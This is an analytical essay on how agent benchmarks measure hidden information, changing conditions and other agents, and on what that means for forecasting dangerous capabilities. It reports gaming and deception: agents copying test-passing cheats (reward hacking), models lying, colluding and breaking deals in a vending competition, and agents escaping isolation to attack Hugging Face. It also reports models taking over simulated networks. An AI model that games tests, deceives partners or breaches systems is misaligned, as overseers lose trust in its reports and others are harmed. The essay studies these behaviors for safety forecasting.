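METR's time horizons don't show how well agents cope when information is hidden, conditions change or someone else interferes. The most informative tests run the same task twice, once with an assumption and once without it. If the score is lower without the assumption, its removal is the likely cause, although most of these pairs of runs also differ in other ways.

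### Customers who hold the facts

In *τ-bench* (2024), an agent handles requests for an airline or an online shop. A second language model plays the customer, with private instructions about what the customer wants. The agent has to get this information from the customer, obtain the customer's authorization and then change the company's records. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes only if the final database is exactly correct and the customer has received the information the task requires.

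*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also gives the customer some of the controls. In its telecom tasks, a phone has lost its data connection, perhaps because it is in airplane mode. Only the customer can read the phone's status or change its settings, while the agent sees the account records. Barres and colleagues also tested a solo version, in which the agent received a written summary of the problem and operated the phone itself. GPT-4.1 completed 34 percent of the tasks with a customer, 18 percentage points fewer than on its own, and o4-mini completed 25 points fewer. The drop combines the effects of three assumptions, because in the solo version the agent can get the hidden information itself, nobody else takes part, and the summary includes what counts as success.

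Most of that drop must be gone by now. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, lists two models at 99.1 percent on its *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* results page when the customer is included, or about one failure in 114 tasks. The tasks have been public since June 2025, so some of the gain may come from training on similar ones.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test in which the agent works for a bank and has to search 698 internal documents. An average task depends on about 19 of them. The agent can't use many of its tools until it finds them in the documents. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending, and many agents fail because they don't work out that the order matters.

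Models also attempted these tasks with the necessary documents supplied. Claude Opus 4.5 then passed 39.7 percent, against 24.7 percent when it had to search, and GPT-5.2 passed 32.7 percent, against 25.5 percent. Most failures therefore had some cause other than hidden information. The gap of seven to 15 points probably overstates the effect of hiding the information. When Shi and colleagues gave the models the whole collection, so that nothing was hidden, the best score was only about 12 percent. The supplied documents helped largely because somebody had already picked out the relevant ones.

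The best score on the banking tasks has since doubled to 51.3 percent, for Qwen3.8 Max, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Without a comparable score for newer models given the documents, it's unclear whether they have become better at finding information or at using it.

These tests still guarantee a fairly cooperative customer who types clear messages. The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found errors in 47 percent of airline conversations and 16 percent of telecom ones, although only 13 and 6 percent of conversations had an error that made the task impossible. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured differences between simulated and real users' behavior on 165 τ-bench tasks. In *τ-Voice*, where customers speak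 instead of typing, voice agents passed 31 to 51 percent of tasks even with clean audio, while GPT-5 passed 85 percent in text. Barres reported in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models that don't reason before answering.

### A dungeon that appears as the agent explores

NetHack is a computer game in which a character descends through more than 50 levels of a randomly generated dungeon. The map appears only as the player explores, a game can take over 10,000 actions, and death is permanent. The usual score is the percentage of human games that ended in a win, among those that got as far as the agent did. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a game by GPT-6 Astra, which scored 20.6 percent, as the best published before its own.

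Fox and colleagues gave agents a log of everything they had seen and done, which they could search with code. With the log, GPT-5.6 scored 25.7 percent in its best first game. The agents then played five games in a row, keeping the log throughout. GPT-5.6's best game in each series averaged 24.5 percent, compared with 13.5 percent without the log, and its highest score in any game was 40.8 percent. But all five games in a series used the same random seed, which would normally generate the same dungeon each time. If it did, some of the improvement came from the agent having already seen the map.

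NetHack's rules also stay fixed, and a model probably knows them from training. There are no matching scores from games with the whole map visible, so a forecaster can't use these scores to estimate how much the hidden map lowers an agent's score.

### Simulated and real shops

*Vending-Bench* (2025) has an agent run a simulated vending machine. Each task is simple, but the first agents often did worse as the simulation went on. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the business runs for a simulated year and the score is averaged over five runs. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent, and some deliveries arrive late. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* adds that demand varies with the day, season, weather and price. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the leader at one point in 2026, with an average final balance of $7,204. Andon Labs, the AI safety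 company that built the test, has estimated that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000.

Most of this variation, such as a Christmas rush, doesn't break the stationarity assumption. A supplier that fails without warning comes closer to breaking it, but there is no matching version with reliable suppliers to show how much such failures cost. *AutoVend* (2026) lists similar tests that use supermarkets and online stores and also score a business mainly by the money it makes.

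Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The store lost money, and employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic reports that in a second phase with newer models, loss-making weeks largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London.

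A real shop provides better evidence than a simulation because it faces changes that no test designer planned. But Anthropic kept altering the set-up, for example by giving the agent customer-management software. OpenAI's engineers similarly retrained their Dota agent after each update to the game. The shop agent made its profits with people on hand to fix problems, and even then The Decoder reports continuing trouble with the law and with customers who manipulated the agent.

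### Code that changes during the task

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the cleanest comparison for changing conditions. An agent begins to fix a fault in a software project. Partway through, the test saves the project and the agent's history, then continues twice from that point. One continuation runs normally, while in the other something relevant changes, such as a colleague's code, a running program or the user's goal. The test has 120 scenarios, and the change comes at nine different points in each.

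All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.4 percent of the undisturbed continuations and 24.8 percent of the changed ones. Only 30 percent of its undisturbed successes had a matching success after the change. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol was working on a fault in the web framework Django when a colleague added a feature. The agent used the feature at first, then deleted it while fixing the fault. All 39 original tests passed, so an ordinary benchmark would have recorded a success.

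Changes to tools and sessions were among the hardest to handle. In these scenarios, commands that used to work stop working, and the agent has to find the currently permitted way to do the same thing. Of all these tests, this is the most similar to an administrator changing the passwords. No system completed any pair of these continuations, or any pair in which information the agent had already gathered went out of date.

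Strict scoring may partly explain why 17 systems of very different ability scored zero. A changed continuation has to pass extra checks, including whether the agent rechecked the current state where the scenario required it. It also fails if the agent destroys a colleague's work, which an attacker might not mind. The drop from 67 to 25 percent would therefore probably be smaller for someone who only wants the main job done.

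Failing to notice the change is only part of the agents' difficulty. For five systems, Huang and colleagues announced the change, let the agent refresh its view of the project and removed the outdated conversation. The success rate for pairs rose by only six to nine percentage points, to between 11 and 18 percent. Letting the agents write more text helped up to about four times the normal limit, but hardly beyond that.

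The share of successes that survive a change doesn't rise with ability. It was 30 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 35 percent for Kimi K2.6, which succeeded on only 20.5 percent of undisturbed continuations. A catalogue would record this weakness, which an ordinary coding score would hide. But the eight best systems on undisturbed work ranked in the same order after a change, so a forecaster could have used an ordinary score to predict which agents would cope best, though not how poorly they would all cope.

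SWE-Shift still guarantees that each run has only one change, made by someone with authority, and that the agent can discover it and recover. A security team, by contrast, makes repeated changes and tries to leave an intruder no way to recover. Two other tests make changes harder to detect. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), the hidden rules of an environment change without notice, and the agent has to realize that it should explore again. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes what the tools do and makes some actions fail at random. All three tests appeared between August and October 2026, too recently for a forecaster to identify a trend.

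### Learning that lasts beyond one task

Testing whether adaptation lasts requires a series of tasks, because an agent might adapt to a new password system today and have to work it out again tomorrow. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) introduces ReScopeBench, in which an agent does 16 to 32 tasks in a row while rules, permissions or tools change up to three times. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) updates an environment from one version to the next, as companies do with their software. In both, what the agent learned earlier may still be useful or may have become wrong.

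Agents can fail to learn across tasks even when conditions don't change. Epoch AI had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 play the card game Earthborne Rangers 30 times each. The models had the rulebook, a card database and the game's map, and they knew that only the last fifth of the games counted. Their scores didn't improve and stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21.

The NetHack agents did improve from game to game, but they had a complete log and probably played in the same dungeon each time. Epoch AI explains that in the current version of the Earthborne Rangers test, an agent can keep specific information only in its own notes once the harness has condensed older text. Fox and colleagues found that in the ARC-AGI-3 games, note-taking tools added little for agents that already had the log, and agents without a log did much worse even though they wrote many notes. Poor memory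 in the harness may therefore explain part of the failure to learn. If so, a better harness could suddenly improve lasting learning, much as better memory improved ARC-AGI-3 scores.

### Rivals and trading partners

Poker, StarCraft and Diplomacy programs beat other players years ago, but each could play only its own kind of game. In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs reported on a competition in which the general models Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines on the same simulated street for a year and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). The model finished first, with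 an average balance of $11,182.

This is fair evidence that a general model can make money while others work against it. It doesn't show how much harder rivals make the job, because there are no results for the same models on the same street without competitors. The rivals were also language models, which may be easier to deceive than people. A friendly copy of the same model is easier to bargain with than a hostile stranger. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where Claude agents traded with one another on behalf of real people, one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself, and the seller, also Claude, responded enthusiastically.

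More capable models also don't consistently treat others better or worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes deceptive and power-seeking behavior in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and Mythos Preview, an improvement in Opus 4.8, and a regression in Claude Fable 5. A catalogue entry recording only that agents can do business among rivals would leave out these differences.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

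The presence of other agents can change how an agent behaves even when it doesn't make the task harder. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told the agent to say so if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by having its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

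When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In other experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which the system labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too. When the record contained only honest work, 4 percent cheated. The agents ran on the same model and had the same rule against cheating in both cases.

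Approval increased cheating even when agents had no cheat to copy. When lone agents were given one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, four of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. Agents also cheated after seeing cheats that had mostly been rejected. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and that any visible cheat also shows them a method that works.

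Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters was only 12 percent after three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating doesn't always spread.

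OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for about 16,000 of the 20,000 agents, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Results also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

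A forecaster who had tested GPT-5.6 Luna only by itself would have expected 7 percent of agents to cheat, but the rate was about 13 times as high among agents that had seen an accepted cheat. The risk grows with the number of agents. If each of 16 agents independently had a 7 percent chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat would be 69 percent. If an automatic check accepted that cheat, all the other agents would then see it. Behavior that looks rare in tests of single agents could therefore be common wherever agents share their work. Keeping agents separate may also fail in practice, as it did in July 2026, when supposedly isolated OpenAI agents attacked the Hugging Face platform.

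However, these experiments measure agents' willingness to cheat, not their ability. Agents working alone could already write the cheat but usually obeyed the rule against it. Tests of single agents may give a good estimate of what an agent can do but a poor one of how often it will do it in a group, and a forecast of harm needs both. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of others. A catalogue would need a separate record of how agents behave, because it lists only successes.

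Agents carried cheating over to new problems mainly within a single conversation. There, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Forecasters should therefore consider what memory agents share, as well as the number of agents.

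### Stationarity has the weakest evidence

The evidence that agents no longer need these three assumptions is weakest for stationarity. The table compares how much of its score each model kept when a task no longer met an assumption.

| Task | Model | Assumption in place | Assumption removed | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone repair, with the customer holding the phone | GPT-4.1 | 52% | 34% | 65% |
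| Banking, with documents to find | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Banking, with documents to find | GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 25.5% | 78% |
| Coding, with a change partway through | GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 37% |

GPT-6 Astra, the newest and strongest model in the table, lost the largest share of its score. The comparison is rough, because the coding test applied extra checks after a change. But newer models have almost perfect scores on the phone-repair tasks, and general models have made money against rivals, while no model has had comparable success on a test with unannounced or repeated changes. The game-playing programs also still assumed stationarity.

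Even so, an entry for stationarity should specify the kind of change. GPT-6 Astra completed 57 percent of the pairs in which a collaborator's work affected the project indirectly, but none of those in which its tools or session changed. For forecasting cyberattacks, the most important change to watch is the loss of access that an agent relied on.

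## Statistical studies of which task properties make agents fail

Tests that run the same task with and without an assumption cover only a few assumptions and a few kinds of work. Statistical studies instead record the properties of each task in a large existing set and look for properties that correlate with failure. They can compare many properties at once, but only properties that differ among the tasks.

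### METR's 16 messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues at METR noticed that agents did worse on tasks that resembled untidy real work. To measure this, they listed 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to make real tasks harder than their test tasks. The last column below matches each factor to the nearest of the five assumptions. The matches are approximate and aren't METR's.

| Factor | A task has it if | Nearest assumption |
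|---|---|---|
| Real-life source | It comes from real work or represents it, and nobody has simplified it | None |
| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses | None |
| Hard to reset | The agent can't easily return to the starting point | None |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker professional might well do permanent damage in the first half of the work | None |
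| Dynamic environment | Things change even when the agent does nothing | Stationarity, in part |
| Difficult counterfactuals | The agent can't easily tell whether its own action caused an effect | Known rules |
| Not purely automatic scoring | A program can't do all of the scoring | None |
| Implicit requirements | The result has to be useful in ways the instructions don't state | Known rules |
| Unclear scoring | The agent lacks information about the scoring that would affect its choices | Known rules |
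| Exploited weaknesses | Opponents take advantage of poor play | Single-agent setting |
| No provided check | The agent has no ready-made way to check its answer | None |
| Real-time coordination | The agent has to coordinate with others or manage several processes at once | Single-agent setting, in part |
| Self-modification | The agent has to change its own code or build itself a tool | None |
| Self-improvement | The agent has to make itself better at a wide range of tasks | None |
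| Information seeking | The agent has to find out things it couldn't know in advance | Observability or known rules |
| Novel situation | An unusual condition causes much of the difficulty | None |

Seven of the 16 factors have some connection to the five assumptions. None concerns the horizon, because the analysis accounts for task length separately. The factor for dynamic environments only partly covers stationarity, because it includes environments whose rules stay the same, such as a server whose traffic rises and falls while the agent works.

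Two contractors and a researcher marked each of 16 messiness factors as present or absent in METR's 104 longer tasks, which take people at least a minute. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

They then compared each task's success rate with the rate that the time-horizon curve predicts from its length. If the curve predicts 60 percent and agents succeed 44 percent of the time, the task's excess success is −16 percentage points. Each additional messiness point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, so two extra messiness factors would typically come with a gap of that size. Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained (R² = 0.25).

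A quarter is a lot for such a crude count, which gives an opponent the same weight as an unclear scoring rule. But the total doesn't show which factors lowered success. Other agents and changing conditions probably contributed little, since METR's tasks rarely involve either. The 8-point figure also can't hold for much messier work, because it would put the success rate on the research paper 47 to 96 points below that on an average METR task, which would often be less than zero.

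Kwa and colleagues say they chose the factors partly because models at the time seemed to struggle with them. The factors may therefore predict failure less well for models released long before or after the analysis.

### A lower level but the same trend

Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau or a much slower trend on messier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half of the task set. Forecasters need to know whether messiness slowed progress as well as whether it lowered success.

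On this evidence, messiness delays agents' progress by a fixed amount of time. A rise of 40 points in 28 months is about 1.4 points a month, so a factor that lowers scores by 8 points sets agents back by nearly six months. A forecaster could add a fixed delay for messier work to a forecast based on an ordinary benchmark score, without needing a catalogue of assumptions. The catalogue would be more useful if agents improved much more slowly whenever an assumption was missing, because the delay would then grow and the ordinary score would become increasingly misleading.

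This result is weaker than it looks, because most tasks in the "messier half" are only moderately messy (the average score is 3.2) and the comparison doesn't isolate any single assumption. SWE-Shift did isolate changes partway through a task, and found that GPT-6 Astra kept no larger a share of its successes after a change than a much weaker model did.

Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model in METR's chart succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks. He argues that this should have been the headline result because those tasks are closer to real work. That is a fair warning about how much agents could do at the time. But messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the figure reflects both messiness and length. Success on messier tasks under an hour rose by 40 points, so the best models must have reached at least 40 percent on those. A low success rate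 is also compatible with rapid improvement.

### A messier task that was easier for the model

Kwa and colleagues also made a messier version of one task. The agent had to search a folder of research papers and answer a question about "the AR report". In the messier version, the folders had random numbers for names, the files had names such as "final", and the question no longer said which report to look in.

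When the task no longer named the document, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the model o1 succeeded 50 percent of the time instead of 34. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly.

This is one task with about a hundred runs, so luck may explain part of the difference. The new version also removed a misleading clue, besides hiding information. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about filling in a catalogue by intuition, because a change that doubles the work for people may not make a task harder for a model.

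### A wider search that found almost nothing

In 2026, a researcher using METR's tasks and transcripts tried to find out why agents do much better on some tasks than on others of the same length. GPT-5.4 entered each task's environment with the tools an agent would have and graded the task on about 25 factors, most of them yes-or-no. Several concerned feedback, including whether the agent could easily check its score and whether errors came with useful explanations. Others were whether the agent could undo mistakes, whether familiar methods were enough, and whether the task resembled those in a model's training.

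The researcher compared these grades with the difference between actual success and the success predicted from task length, averaged over OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Before the full analysis, the researcher had named three factors as the most promising, including one that combined a good way to measure progress with no need for new ideas. All three effects were small, and one was in the wrong direction. The only factor on a wider list to pass the test was whether an agent could solve the task by combining methods it already knew, and it passed narrowly, on only one of three statistical measures.

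Testing many factors makes chance findings likely. If none of 25 independent factors had any effect, testing each at a 5 percent risk of error would still produce at least one "effect" 72 percent of the time. The analysis therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. For 25 tests, the threshold for each factor would be 0.2 percent. The correction is strict, especially when factors overlap, but few factors would have passed even without it.

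The researcher still believes that agents' strengths are uneven and offers several reasons why the analysis may have missed the cause:

- All the tasks are software tasks that a program can score, so they may be too similar.
- GPT-5.4 may have misjudged some factors, and yes-or-no grades lose detail.
- The success rates are noisy, partly because a model that cheats scores zero even on a task it could have solved.
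- The human times are imperfect, and some tasks use websites that have changed since people attempted them.
- Several causes may matter at once and overlap in complicated ways.

From reading transcripts, the researcher suspects that agents do best on tasks that resemble their training or that they can improve step by step.

This result counts somewhat against the catalogue, which also relies on simple, checkable properties. But none of the study's factors covered whether the rules changed or opponents interfered, so it hardly tested those two assumptions. It is more informative about feedback and familiarity.

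Human completion times don't seem to fully explain which tasks models fail. Kwa and colleagues found that excess success had an average correlation of 0.38 between pairs of models, so a task that was unexpectedly hard for one model tended to be hard for others. This could reflect a real property of the tasks or errors in the human times, because if the recorded time for a task is too short, every model will seem to do worse than expected on it.

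### How a narrow set of tasks hides an effect

A property can have a large effect and still barely show up in a study's results if few tasks have it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 percent of tasks in which nothing changes and on 30 percent of equally long tasks in which something does. The true effect is 30 percentage points.

Now suppose a researcher has 100 tasks, of which only four involve a change. The agent has a 35 percent chance of succeeding on at least two of those four, which would make change seem to do little harm. The standard error of the measured difference, its typical error from chance, is about 23 points. An effect of 30 points is only 1.3 times as large, so the researcher would probably report no clear effect.

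If 50 of the 100 tasks involve a change, the standard error falls to about 9.5 points. The same effect is then 3.2 standard errors, large enough to remain significant after correcting for 25 tests. The property also explains more of the variation in success, 9 percent instead of 1.4 percent, although its effect on each task is the same. If no task involves a change, no statistical method can estimate the effect from the results.

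METR's tasks are much closer to the first set than to the second in how stationary their environments are and whether they involve other agents. METR's results therefore can't show that agents no longer need these assumptions, or that the assumptions never mattered.

### Predicting success from the demands of a task

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result with a broader set of tasks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, they graded 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. The levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A question about what someone falsely believes might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with quantities.

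GPT-4o assigned the demand levels, and its grades agreed well with those of five people on a sample. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time on questions whose other demands are no higher. This is the same idea as METR's time horizon, with level of demand in place of the time a task takes a human.

In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues show how such a profile explains results that a benchmark's label doesn't. A small DeepSeek model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It was tested on two benchmarks that are both described as tests of mathematical reasoning. It scored 90.5 percent on the one whose typical questions have levels of 2 or less on those scales, and 13.3 percent on the one whose levels are around 4 or 5.

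For each model, Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict success from the 18 levels and from how easily someone could guess the answer. They measured how often the program gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The programs averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions scored 0.84, 0.79 and 0.69. The scales therefore had an advantage only on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, which matter more to a forecaster.

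Several differences could explain why this method worked when the search through METR's tasks didn't. Zhou and colleagues had about 150 times as many items, graded demands by level, and used all the scales together. They also had an easier target, because they predicted success itself, while the other study tried to explain only the differences in success that task length left unexplained. One of the 18 scales is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, so task length may account for part of the method's success.

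The scales support the idea that a list of task properties can predict success on unfamiliar tasks. They don't test the five assumptions, since the items are written questions in which nothing changes and nobody else acts. Most benchmarks rate zero even on the scale for understanding other minds, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their tasks require agent-like behavior. Their predictions also concern models they had already tested, while a forecast of dangerous capability has to cover models that don't exist yet. For o1, the strongest model in the study, the predictions' accuracy on new benchmarks was only 0.71, which they attribute largely to a shortage of very hard questions.

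In the 2026 version, Zhou and colleagues also required a benchmark to have a wide range of levels on the abilities it claims to measure and low levels on all others. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. A catalogue could use the same check. A test of stationarity, for example, would need tasks with different amounts of change and few other difficulties. Otherwise, an agent might fail for reasons unrelated to the change.

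### One ability score for coding agents

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, applied a similar method to agents that write software. They gave each language model and each harness an ability score, and each task a difficulty score. The probability of success is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m + s − d))),

where m is the model's ability, s is the harness's contribution and d is the task's difficulty. When ability and difficulty are equal, the agent succeeds half the time.

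Ge and colleagues used features of the instructions, existing code, tests and correct solution to estimate the difficulty of tasks no agent had tried. A language model graded 15 of the features, including how easily an agent could verify its work. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, predictions for unseen tasks scored 0.76 to 0.84 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for a method that used only each agent's average success. Predictions from the graded features scored 0.70 and 0.74 on two unseen benchmarks. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* raises the practical objection that a language model may grade the same task differently each time.

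The formula's accuracy is a challenge to the catalogue. It predicted the results of new combinations of known models and harnesses with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.93 on tasks that other agents had tried. A single number per agent is therefore enough to predict results well within one coding benchmark. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) cautions that a fitted difficulty score can also reflect strict grading, unfamiliar material and noise. A missing assumption could affect the score in the same way, by making a task harder for every agent without changing which agents do best.

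A list of assumptions is most useful when agents rank differently depending on which assumptions hold, so that an agent with a high overall score fails tasks that a weaker one completes. The coding benchmarks rarely show this because most of their tasks share the same assumptions.

### Feedback as a possible sixth assumption

The strongest candidate for a sixth assumption is clear feedback that lets the agent find out quickly and easily how well it is doing. An agent can lack this feedback even when it knows what counts as success. For example, an agent working for a shop may know exactly how the owner calculates profit but see the accounts only at the end of the month.

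METR staff and contractors who read transcripts found that every model often struggled to judge its own solution without tests or another easy check. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function while limiting its queries. Models also did poorly on METR's judgment tasks, which supports the finding from the transcripts. Success on long tasks depends heavily on noticing mistakes.

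How quickly a task gives feedback may also help distinguish between dangers. An intruder usually learns at once whether a stolen password works, while someone trying to grow a virus may wait days to learn whether a step succeeded. None of the original five assumptions directly covers this difference.

However, the evidence doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effects of related task properties. The hidden-function tasks also withheld the rules and limited the number of attempts. In the formal model, an unseen result is part of the hidden state, so a theorist could classify missing feedback as an observability problem. The 2026 search graded several kinds of feedback and found no clear effect, although METR's tasks may vary too little in feedback to reveal one.

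Another risk is choosing the list to fit the failures. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own factors, and it applies equally to any item somebody adds after seeing where agents struggle. A sixth yes-or-no item would double the combinations from 32 to 64, with no additional dangerous events to test them against.

Feedback therefore provisionally belongs in the catalogue, with the time and cost of each check recorded instead of whether a check is available. Ge and colleagues suggest testing causes by building versions of a task that differ in only one respect. To test feedback this way, researchers could give agents a scoring tool in half of their attempts at each task, keeping the instructions and the final scoring the same throughout.

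## Conditions under which dangerous capabilities have appeared

The studies of task properties cover mostly harmless work, so they can't show which assumptions an agent has to do without before it can do serious harm. The table lists the main dangerous-capability results of 2025 and 2026. Its last two columns are inferences from published descriptions of the tests and of one real incident.

| Date | Model | Result | Assumptions dropped | Assumptions that held |
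|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Helped people write better plans for obtaining a biological weapon | None | All five |
| June–August 2025 | Language models of the time | No clear help to novices in a laboratory | None | All five |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Took over a weakly defended simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts | Observability, short horizon, known rules in part | Stationarity, single-agent setting |
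| July 2026 | An internal OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke into Hugging Face's real systems | Observability, known rules, short horizon, single-agent setting, stationarity in part | None fully |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Took over a hardened simulated network in every completed run | Observability, short horizon, known rules in part | Stationarity and single-agent setting, largely |

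### Simulated networks without defenders

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attack skills safely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

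Mythos Preview did not need full observability or a short horizon, since it had to discover the network as it went and follow a plan over many steps. It also had no guide to the company's particular systems, although it probably knew common software from training. The other two assumptions held because, according to AISI, the range had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access.

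AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of the same model had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a 30 percent success rate from a 60 percent one, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

AISI also measures time horizons for short, self-contained cyber tasks, defined as the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can't measure by how much, because its longest task takes a person 12 hours and Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks of eight hours or more.

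In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, showed that agents still missed hard-to-find parts of the network, struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in, and left warning signs when the network had defenses. These weaknesses correspond to the assumptions of observability, a short horizon and, loosely, a single-agent setting. A catalogue compiled that month could have listed all three as remaining barriers to reliable attacks.

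On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results from a much harder range, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The models received no guidance beyond their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

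*OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the true success rate were below 78 percent, twelve successes in a row would have less than a 5 percent chance. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

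Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models did original security research, forming hypotheses and designing experiments to test them. AISI hadn't seen this in its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy removed a guarantee that isn't among the five assumptions, namely that a way in exists. The designers of The Last Ones had made sure there was one, but Zero Energy's designers deliberately planted none. Little had changed since April in the five assumptions themselves. The network had automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. It was also small and had no real users, so little would have changed during a run. Stationarity and the single-agent setting therefore largely held. Zorz adds that a set-up error let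 the models skip an intended first stage, and that AISI had switched off one security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation.

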